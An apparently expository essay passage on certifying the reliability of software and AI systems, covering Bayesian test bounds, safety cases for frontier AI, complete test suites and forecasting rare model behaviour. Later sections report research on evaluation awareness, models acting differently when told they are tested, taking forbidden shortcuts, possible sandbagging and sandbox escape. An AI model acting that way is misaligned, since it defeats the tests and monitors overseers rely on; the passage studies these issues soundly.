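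The assessor also needs only a lower bound on θ. When m = n, the guarantee simplifies to 2√θ/(1 + √θ), which is still 83 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 48 per cent at θ = 0.1. So a cautious assessor can say something useful about the near future without claiming that perfection is likely.

These replies give people a way to argue about θ, but not to measure it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result when failure rates are extremely low. In the flight example, raising θ from 0.9 to 0.999 reduced the required testing by a factor of 111, and that entire reduction came from a judgement. A combined certificate therefore has to list θ among its assumptions, with the reasons for the chosen value.

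The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, further passes can reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent sure that the tests are independent and the failure rate is one in 10,000, and give the other 10 per cent to the possibility that the system fails in 1 per cent of situations but every test repeats the same situation. After 10,000 passes, confidence in the lower rate falls to 77 per cent, and after 50,000 to 6 per cent, because independent tests should have produced a failure by then. If the assessor had given 50 of the original 90 percentage points to the system having no faults, confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would have settled near 83 per cent.

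*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors state how confident they are that tests are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, instead of assuming independence outright. For some of these beliefs, the conservative answer matches the one from ordinary Bayesian inference.

### Networks with a simpler partner

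Learned systems face a more serious difficulty. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any network in real use is perfect, and if a network certainly has faults, θ is zero and the bound is useless.

The strength of this argument depends on the specification. A small controller can satisfy the braking rule perfectly, and researchers have already used verifiers to prove similar rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If the specification is "detects every pedestrian in every camera image", θ is close to zero for any network now in use.

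A network that will certainly make mistakes can still be used in a system that has a simpler backup. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Suppose a network fails to brake in one approach in 10,000, and that testing can establish this rate. A short conventional program with its own radar can also apply the brakes, and has a 0.001 probability of being faulty. The car fails to brake only if the network fails on that approach and the program is faulty. Whether the program is faulty does not depend on which approach comes next, so the two probabilities multiply, and the risk is at most one in ten million per approach.

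Multiplying the failure rates of two networks would be invalid because their failures tend to coincide, like those of several versions of one program. Whether the program has a fault, by contrast, is fixed and does not vary with the difficulty of the approach. The result is still an average over the assessor's uncertainty, and if the program is faulty, the real risk could be as high as one in 10,000. The product would also be too low if a mistake affected both estimates, such as a misunderstanding of what the car must do.

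### Assurance cases

Engineers usually present such mixed arguments in an *assurance case*, also called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that anyone writing a safety case must first draw a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate. Work on the safety case begins with the system's design and continues until the system goes out of service.

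For the braking car, the main claim might be that it stops before hitting a stationary obstacle on a dry road, from speeds of up to 15 metres per second, in all but a very small share of approaches. The supporting claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The controller commands at least 9,000 newtons at every reading below 20 metres | Branch and bound over all inputs | Proof |
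| A car that receives this force stops within 19.5 metres | Calculation from weight, speed and reading interval | Proof from a model |
| The brakes and tyres deliver the force | Measured stops on dry roads | Test |
| The sensor overstates the distance by less than half a metre in all but one in 10,000 approaches | About 30,000 approaches without a larger error | Statistical test, 95 per cent confidence |
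| The car operates only in these conditions | Speed limiter and rules of use | Restriction, checked in operation |

The sensor's half-metre tolerance in the fourth row is the margin left by the calculation in the second row. If heavier passengers lengthened the stopping distance to 19.8 metres, that tolerance would shrink to 20 centimetres and the testers would have to recheck their data. The format makes such dependencies visible, but it does not strengthen a weak claim, and the whole case can still fail because of a risk that nobody included.

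### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 several groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended them for both companies' own rules and government regulation, citing their use in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguished four arguments a developer could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

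The evidence for safety cases has come mostly from tests. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), written with what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, bases its cases on evaluations of whether a model hides its capabilities and goals while pursuing its own aims. AISI describes its own safety case sketches as a complement to empirical evaluations. They cover risks from loss of control and autonomy in models more advanced than today's. In a set of safety case sketches from 2024, Anthropic's researchers say a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. They want an argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

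Anthropic's sketches also assume that developers cannot rule out the model deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The zero-failure bound and the θ bound both require the system to behave the same way in testing as in use, and such a model might not.

OpenAI took up safety cases for training in September 2026, about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

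The guidelines have three technical parts:

- *Alignment training* aims to make bad behaviour less likely. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it. The evidence comes from data reviews and behavioural tests.
- *Containment* keeps agents inside a closed computing environment, or sandbox. Developers look for ways out by letting versions of the model from the training run attack the sandbox.
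- *Monitoring* should catch a high share of misaligned actions. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, specifies known types of misalignment, so a good score provides little evidence about types that nobody has seen.

None of the safeguards in these two accounts is a formal proof. The strongest controls govern who reviews the argument. Bu reports that a second team member must write a dissent against each safety case, looking for gaps and estimating the risk independently, and that the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected training immediately. The case then no longer supports its conclusion, like the θ bound after a single failure. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

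OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and relies on several layers of protection, so that others can prevent harm if one fails. The number of layers alone does not show how much this helps, because the layers may fail together. A model capable enough to deceive a monitor may also be better than most at escaping a sandbox.

A proof could probably contribute most to containment. Whether one program can read another's memory is an exact question about conventional software, and the seL4 work shows that engineers can prove properties of an operating system's core. Developers could then assign a substantial θ to that component and test the model's behaviour separately. They would still need evidence about the network equipment, the staff with access, and everything else outside the proof.

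Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that such cases should decide whether development continues. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. This is the objection to θ on a larger scale. It is strongest against claims about what a model is trying to do, which have neither an exact specification nor a record of comparable systems to support them. Outsiders can check claims about a sandbox more easily, but the sandbox no longer protects people once the developer gives the model access to the world.

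British regulators do not have to settle this dispute yet. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help companies establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements on them.

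## When finitely many tests amount to a proof

An assurance case lists tests and proofs in separate rows, but under the right assumptions a set of tests can itself complete a proof of a universal specification. For that, the testers need independent grounds for excluding the contrived controller g, which fails only on untested inputs, and everything like it. The general principle is:

A finite set of tests certifies a universal specification exactly when every system that satisfies the background assumptions but violates the specification fails at least one test.

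The proof takes two lines:

Passing a finite set of tests proves that an allowed system meets the specification if and only if every allowed system that violates the specification would fail at least one of those tests.

The *fault domain* is the set of systems that testers assume includes the one they are testing. A test set is *complete* if it catches every system in that domain that violates the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) uses these terms for machines with states, but the principle applies equally to neural networks. A smaller fault domain needs fewer tests, but testers must defend a stronger assumption.

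### Testing every input

The weakest useful assumption is that the output depends only on the current input. The fault domain then contains every function on the input space X. For each input nearer than 20 metres, it includes a controller that breaks the braking rule only on that input, so a complete test set must contain every such input.

The list of inputs to test can be short. Suppose the sensors report only whole metres from 0 to 100 and whole metres per second from 0 to 15. There are then 1,616 possible inputs, and the rule applies only to the 320 with a distance below 20 metres. If the controller returns at least 9,000 newtons on all 320, the rule holds, regardless of what the network has learned or how it works internally.

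The list grows quickly with the precision and number of the inputs. At a million tests a second, a computer can test all 4.3 billion values of a single 32-bit reading in 72 minutes, but testing every pair of values from two such readings would take the 585,000 years calculated earlier. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the format of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are about 10²³⁶.

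### A limit on how fast the output can change

Testers can skip some inputs if they know the output cannot change much between nearby inputs. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. L is an upper limit on the function's slope.

The braking controller's rule applies at distances from 0 to 20 metres and speeds from 0 to 15 metres per second. We rescale both readings to run from 0 to 1, measure the force in thousands of newtons, and define the distance between two inputs as the larger of the differences in their two rescaled readings. Suppose the slope is at most 10.

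If the testers place 50 test points along each axis, at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, every input lies within 0.01 of one of the 2,500 grid points. The force there differs from a tested force by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 100 newtons. If all 2,500 tests return at least 9,100 newtons, the controller returns at least 9,000 everywhere in the region. A result below 9,000 refutes the rule. A result between 9,000 and 9,100 doesn't settle it, and the testers need more points nearby.

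With the same slope and safety margin, a system with n inputs requires 50ⁿ tests. Five inputs, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, require 312.5 million tests, which take about five minutes at a million a second. The 784 pixels of the small greyscale image require about 10¹³³² tests.

Rearranging the test points would not reduce the number needed in the worst case. A test that returns exactly 9,100 newtons rules out a violation only for inputs within 0.01 of it, a cube with sides of 0.02. Fewer than 50ⁿ such cubes cannot fill the input space, so some input lies further than 0.01 from every test. A function with slope 10 could return 9,100 at every tested point and fall below 9,000 at that input. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves the general lower bound of (L/2ε)ⁿ tests for slope L and margin ε. In his proof, an opponent gives the same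 answer at every test and chooses the function only after testing stops.

Larger margins reduce the number of tests needed. If the controller returns 10,000 newtons at a grid point, that test covers everything within 0.1, and 25 tests are enough for the whole square. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) shows that the number of tests needed to certify a function's maximum depends mainly on how much of the input space has values close to that maximum. A constant function is therefore among the hardest cases. One test finds its maximum, but certifying it takes roughly (L/ε)ⁿ tests, because there could be a bump in any untested region. The paper's practical example comes from nuclear engineering, where a higher multiplication factor means a greater hazard and safety authorities may want a guaranteed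 limit on it. In high dimensions, even a generous margin leaves too many tests to run. With the 1,000-newton margin, 784 inputs would still take 5⁷⁸⁴ tests, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

Random test points can also cover the space, but many more are needed than with a grid. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, explain that a slope bound removes the violation rate from a statistical guarantee and leaves only the confidence level. For the braking controller, the square can be divided into 10,000 cells with sides of 0.01, small enough that a test anywhere in a cell covers the whole cell. If each of M random tests is equally likely to land in any of K cells, the probability that some cell stays empty is at most K(1 − 1/K)ᴹ, a formula that *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) uses for the same purpose. About 122,000 tests are needed to bring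 this bound below 5 per cent, 49 times as many as the grid requires. If they all pass, the universal rule is established with 95 per cent confidence.

Samari and colleagues consider both approaches suitable mainly for simulators, because testers must be able to start the system from many separate states. The number of tests required is a larger obstacle. The 2026 paper *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* combines random samples with a slope bound to certify a learned controller with d state variables. The error after N samples shrinks like N^(−1/(d+2)), so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples with two state variables and 4,096 times as many with ten.

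### Proving the slope bound

The grid argument depends on the slope limit of 10, which tests cannot establish. Testers can divide the change in output between two tested inputs by the distance between them, but this shows only that the slope is *at least* that large somewhere. The steepest part of the function may lie between the tests, which is also where an undetected violation would be. Scrivens multiplies a sampled slope by five as a precaution, which makes an error less likely but does not rule it out.

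Someone therefore has to derive the bound from the network's weights. A plain ReLU network always has a finite maximum slope, and a verifier can bound it by combining the weights layer by layer, but such bounds tend to be loose. For the two-input network in the section on formal proof, adding up the absolute weights in each layer and multiplying the results gives a bound of 4, although the true maximum is 2. Doubling the bound doubles the number of grid points on each axis, which multiplies the number of tests by 4 with two inputs and by 32 with five.

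Some systems have no slope bound. The earlier controller that fails between 14.20 and 14.21 metres per second has a jump at each end of that interval. A network may vary smoothly while the program around it jumps, for instance when the program applies the brakes only if the network's score exceeds a threshold. The testers then need a slope bound for the score rather than for the braking force.

Other kinds of structure can replace the slope bound. A function is *monotone* if, for each input, its output either never falls or never rises as that input rises. Suppose that the braking force never falls when the obstacle gets nearer or the car goes faster. The force is then lowest at the greatest distance and lowest speed in the region, so a single test at 20 metres and zero speed proves the rule if it returns at least 9,000 newtons. Samari and colleagues give transport networks and chemical reactions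 as examples of monotone systems. A designer can also guarantee that a ReLU network is monotone by giving it the closeness of the obstacle and the speed as inputs and making all its weights zero or positive, so that its output can never fall as either input rises.

### Machines with a known number of states

So far, a test has been a single input. A system with memory can respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs, so its testers have to try sequences of inputs, and there are infinitely many of those. A finite test set can still be complete if the testers know the maximum number of *states* the system's memory can be in. Cleaveland notes that discrete control models in Simulink, a design tool common in the car industry, are *finite-state machines*. Each state is one combination of values of the model's variables, and each input produces an output and a next state.

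Edward Moore asked in 1956 how to tell from the outside whether an unknown machine matches a known design. The standard answer, the *W-method*, comes from M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978). Kocsis and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts a sequence if its last letter but one is an a. The design has four states. The testers can reset the machine to its starting state, and they build their tests as follows:

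1. They find a sequence that leads to each state of the design. The empty sequence, a, ab and aa will do. This is the *state cover*.
2. They find a set of sequences that tells the states apart, the *characterisation set*. Here it contains the empty sequence and a. Checking whether the machine accepts now, and whether it accepts after one more a, gives a different pair of answers in each of the four states.
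3. They join every sequence in the state cover to every sequence in the characterisation set, with every possible string of up to k + 1 letters in between. The number k is the allowance for extra states.

With k = 0 this gives 14 different tests. If the real machine has at most four states and passes all 14, it agrees with the design on every sequence of any length. Passing shows that the state cover reached four states that respond differently, so the machine has no others. The extra letter in the middle checks that each letter leads from each of those states to the right next state. If the machine might have k more states than the design, some of them could lie up to k letters beyond the known ones, and the longer middle strings reach them.

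Allowing one extra state raises the number of tests to 29, and two extra states raise it to 59. In general this example needs 15 × 2ᵏ − 1. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that one additional true-or-false variable in a program can double its number of states, so a realistic allowance is often large:

| Forgotten true-or-false variables | Maximum states | Tests |
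|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 239 |
| 2 | 16 | 61,439 |
| 3 | 32 | about 4 billion |

No other method can avoid this kind of growth, because a faulty machine can work like a *combination lock*. For example, suppose a keypad with ten keys should always accept another key. A faulty version with seven states behaves identically until someone enters a particular six-digit code, and then it freezes. Each correct digit moves it one state forward, and each wrong digit sends it back to the start. There are a million such machines, one for each code, and each fails only tests that contain its code, so a complete test set must contain all million codes. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) prove in *Black Box Checking* that, in general, detecting such a freeze in a machine with n states and p possible inputs takes on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps.

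For a braking controller with 1,616 possible readings, the corresponding fault would be that it releases the brakes after a particular series of six readings, and there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible series of that length. A recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from one reading to the next, is even harder to test. If it carries a hundred 32-bit numbers, it has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states, a known and finite bound that is too large for any tester to use.

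Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, which limits how deep the extra states lie instead of how many there are. Their fault domains include machines in which any state can be reached by a sequence from the state cover followed by at most k further inputs. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k. Two established test-generation methods are complete for these larger domains, while three others sometimes miss faults. An engineer may find it easier to defend a claim that no fault lies more than three steps from familiar behaviour than one about the total number of states. But a combination lock with a long code violates that assumption, so the testers need some other reason to believe the system does not contain one.

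### Black-box checking

The W-method compares a machine with a complete design, whereas a safety specification is often a single rule, such as "the brakes never release while the obstacle is near". Peled and colleagues showed how to check such a rule on a machine whose inner workings are hidden. The machine must be deterministic, and the testers must know its possible inputs, be able to reset it, and know an upper limit n on its number of states.

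The procedure alternates between learning a model of the machine and testing it:

1. A learning algorithm by Dana Angluin runs short experiments on the machine and proposes a model that fits them.
2. A verifier checks whether the model can break the rule.
3. If it can, the testers try the offending sequence on the real machine. Either the machine breaks the rule too, which settles the matter, or it behaves differently from the model, and the learning algorithm uses the difference to propose a larger model.
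4. If the model obeys the rule, the testers compare it with the machine by the Vasilevskii–Chow method, allowing for more and more states up to n. Any difference again leads to a larger model. If they find none, the real machine obeys the rule.

The final comparison takes the most steps, on the order of l² · n · pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹ for a model with l states, where n is the largest number of states the machine might have and p is the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs and a seven-state model, that is about 3,400 steps if the testers know that the machine has no more than seven states, and 4.9 million if it might have ten. When the machine does break the rule, the exponential part of the step count depends on the machine's actual size rather than the testers' upper bound, so they may find the fault in far fewer steps than they would have needed to prove there was none.

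Peled and colleagues also show that for almost all randomly generated machines, the number of steps needed to find a fault grows only polynomially. Combination locks are rare among such machines. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) reports that the method found 94 per cent of the safety-property violations in a set of industrial benchmarks. These results are encouraging for finding faults, but a certificate still has to rule out the rare exceptions. Testers who have no upper limit on the number of states and run out of time can conclude only that either the machine obeys the rule or both the machine and its shortest violation exceed a certain size.

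### Certifying that a function is nearly right

Testers who cannot rule out every function that violates a property can aim to rule out those that are far from having it. This is called *property testing*, and some functions that come close to having the property will still pass. The best-known example is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1990.

Let f be a function that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a 1 wherever x and y differ. The function is *linear* if

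> f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y.

A linear function on bit strings computes whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. The test picks x and y at random and checks whether f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y). A linear function always passes. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each check fails with probability at least ε.

With ε at 1 per cent, 299 successful checks rule out such a function with 95 per cent confidence. These checks take 897 evaluations, whatever the length of the strings. The testers can then say that f agrees with some linear function on more than 99 per cent of inputs, without knowing which, but they cannot say that f is linear. If someone changes the output of a linear function of 784 bits on a single input, a random check detects the change with a probability of at most 3 in 2⁷⁸⁴.

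Near-linearity is useful because users can correct the remaining errors. To find the right value at x, they pick a random string r and compute f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r). Each of the two strings, x ⊕ r and r, is random on its own, so both answers are right with a probability of at least 98 per cent, even if f is wrong at x itself. A majority vote over eleven random choices of r is wrong fewer than three times in 100 million. The corrected program is therefore very likely to be right on *every* input, including those that an adversary picks.

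This does not help with the braking rule. Linearity relates the outputs at different inputs, so an error at one input creates inconsistencies with others, whereas the braking rule applies to each input separately. A controller's distance from obeying the rule is the fraction of inputs on which it breaks it. Property testing then reduces to estimating the failure rate over uniformly distributed inputs, and observing the correct force at one input does not show that the force at another is correct.

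### Where the assumptions can come from

A finite set of tests cannot show that the system belongs to the fault domain for which the tests are complete. To show by testing that the slope is at most 10, or that the memory has at most eight states, the testers would need a complete test set for that claim, which would require another assumption. Cryptographic work also shows that no feasible amount of testing can distinguish some models with hidden faults from clean ones.

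The most dependable source of such an assumption is the design. If a small program rounds the distance down to a whole metre and the speed up to a whole metre per second before the network receives them, the rule applies to only 320 inputs of the combined controller, and testing them all proves the rule. The rounding loses some precision. Engineers can also clear the system's memory at fixed intervals, which limits the length of the sequences that matter, or choose a network that is monotone by construction. These measures work for any weights the network might learn, so the assumption survives retraining, although the testers have to repeat the tests.

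If the design does not provide a usable assumption, analyzing the finished system may provide one. A verifier can derive a slope bound from the weights, and an engineer with the source code can count the state variables. Both methods require somebody to look inside the system. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret could let an independent laboratory derive the slope bound in confidence and publish only the number. The regulator could then run the 2,500 braking tests without seeing the network, but would have to trust the laboratory's proof.

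## Whether a test or a proof carries over to the deployed system

Suppose the braking controller has passed its 2,995 random tests, and a verifier has proved the braking rule for every input. The tests bound the violation rate for readings like those the testers drew. The proof covers the network as its engineers described it, on a road as they modelled it. The car's owner cares how the chip in the car behaves on an actual road, and neither result establishes that without further assumptions.

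A test certificate carries over to the deployed system only if the test inputs follow the deployment distribution, the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and nobody changes it afterwards. A proof carries over only if its specification captures what people want, its model of the environment is accurate, the chip computes what the proof assumes, and the code around the network is reliable. Neither method can establish its own assumptions through more tests from the same source or another proof about the same model.

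### Inputs in testing and in use

Suppose the testers drew their inputs from flowing traffic and certified a violation rate of at most 0.001. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the readings in real use come from stop-and-go queues, which the testers never sampled. The controller could fail on all of those readings, so the violation rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021, which is 21 times the certified limit.

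If no group of inputs is more than w times as probable in use as in testing, the violation rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With w = 3, a certificate that the rate in testing is at most 0.001 still supports a limit of 0.003 in use. But the testers can learn w only from records of real driving.

*Science of Safe AI* gives examples of the mismatch between testing and deployment. Researchers usually attack vision systems with small numerical changes to an image, but on the road the changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. In medicine, every new patient may differ from all the patients in the data.

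Developers of language models acknowledge this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, includes tests made from conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. These rates are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they do not bound the failure rate in use. OpenAI also writes in the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes OpenAI as writing in December 2026 that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". The company now also uses AI agents to search for failures, but according to the same article, the results depend on the agents' access and resources and do not show how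 often a failure occurs in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

The braking controller computes a fixed function of two numbers, so it returns the same force for the same reading in a laboratory as on a road. For this controller, the second premise therefore follows from the first. A language model's input is much longer and may contain signs that a situation is artificial. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's examples are tool outputs that contradict one another, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem to have been placed there to provoke a reaction. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*.

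*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's rating was the probability that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The ratings ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the company's highest rating.

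A rating of 0.89 also limits how similar the two collections can be. Let t be the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two collections give to any one set of transcripts. No model can achieve a rating above

> 1 − (1 − t)²/2,

so t must be at least 0.53. If the same were true of a test campaign and real use, the first premise would be badly wrong. The figure applies to these collections only. Many of the test transcripts are short exam questions, which nobody would mistake for a day's work, and Li and colleagues say that their real conversations, which come from public sources, are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. They also measured what models can recognise when somebody asks them, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

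Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which also gives evidence about unprompted awareness of being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that remarks about being in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one of OpenAI's training runs. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

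Anthropic's concern about evaluation awareness in its 2026 models grew over the year. In May it wrote that evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour but was a trend worth watching. In June it described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model does not always mention its awareness. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

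Researchers can examine a network's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested but doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for individual turns of the test conversations. Only the internal activity showed awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, only the text did in 0.8 per cent, and both did in 0.3 per cent. Someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of these turns. Another 9.4 per cent of all turns were unclear.

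Anthropic later counted how often the model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a second model judged whether that activity linked the awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a link in 43 per cent of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

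### Better or worse behaviour in tests

A model that recognises a test need not behave better in it. The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed.

Some experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that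 ten mostly older models also followed rules more often when a cue suggested that somebody might be monitoring their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). This could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic pointed out that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check in real use.

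Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI found the opposite effect when they compared six models on a test called "respect warnings" with similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. Their success seemed to depend on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when they took the warning for a planted instruction that they should resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

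So a failure rate from tests may be too high or too low. A certificate could allow for this if somebody knew an upper limit on the error. For example, if the failure rate in use were never more than five times the rate in tests, as the two figures for Fable 5.2 might suggest, the testers could aim for a test rate of 0.0002 instead of 0.001, which would require 14,978 passes instead of 2,995. No developer has published such a limit. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives little idea of how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

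More realistic tests would help, and OpenAI has tried building them from anonymised real conversations. But a model can still detect such a test if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. OpenAI also finds that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Even when tests perfectly resemble real use, a deployed system usually handles far more queries than were tested. If a language model answers 900 random queries safely, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 300. At a rate near that limit, the model could still fail about 300 times in the next 90,000 queries.

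Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each query by using its *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. If the unwanted behaviour is producing a specific sentence, researchers with access to the model can calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model gives to each word, even if the sentence never appears in any test. Nine hundred queries that all produced safe answers can therefore have different elicitation probabilities, some much higher than others.

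The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that for large n

> −ln p(n) is roughly A · n^(−k),

where A and k are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and use them to calculate p(n) for a much larger n.

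Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and by the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. One query in 10,000 should therefore exceed 10⁻⁴, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002. A developer who expects 100,000 queries could predict from 1,000 harmless answers that some user will probably send a query that elicits a harmful answer about once in 500 attempts.

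Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small test sets and large "deployment" sets. They used the test sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment sets. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of set sizes, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. In another experiment, the researchers used 100,000 different sets of instructions to assign a model various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to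 seek power or avoid being switched off. The average error in the forecast of the highest probability was 0.05.

Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, though the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

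These results are good for a forecast, but they are not a certificate. The method gives no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues leave estimates of its uncertainty to later work. It also relies on the formula holding beyond the test data, much as RoMA relies on the bell curve. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a hidden trigger that always produces the unwanted behaviour, while all the others follow the formula. A test of 900 queries has a 98 per cent chance of missing the trigger. If the test misses it, the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 0.002, while the true value is 1.

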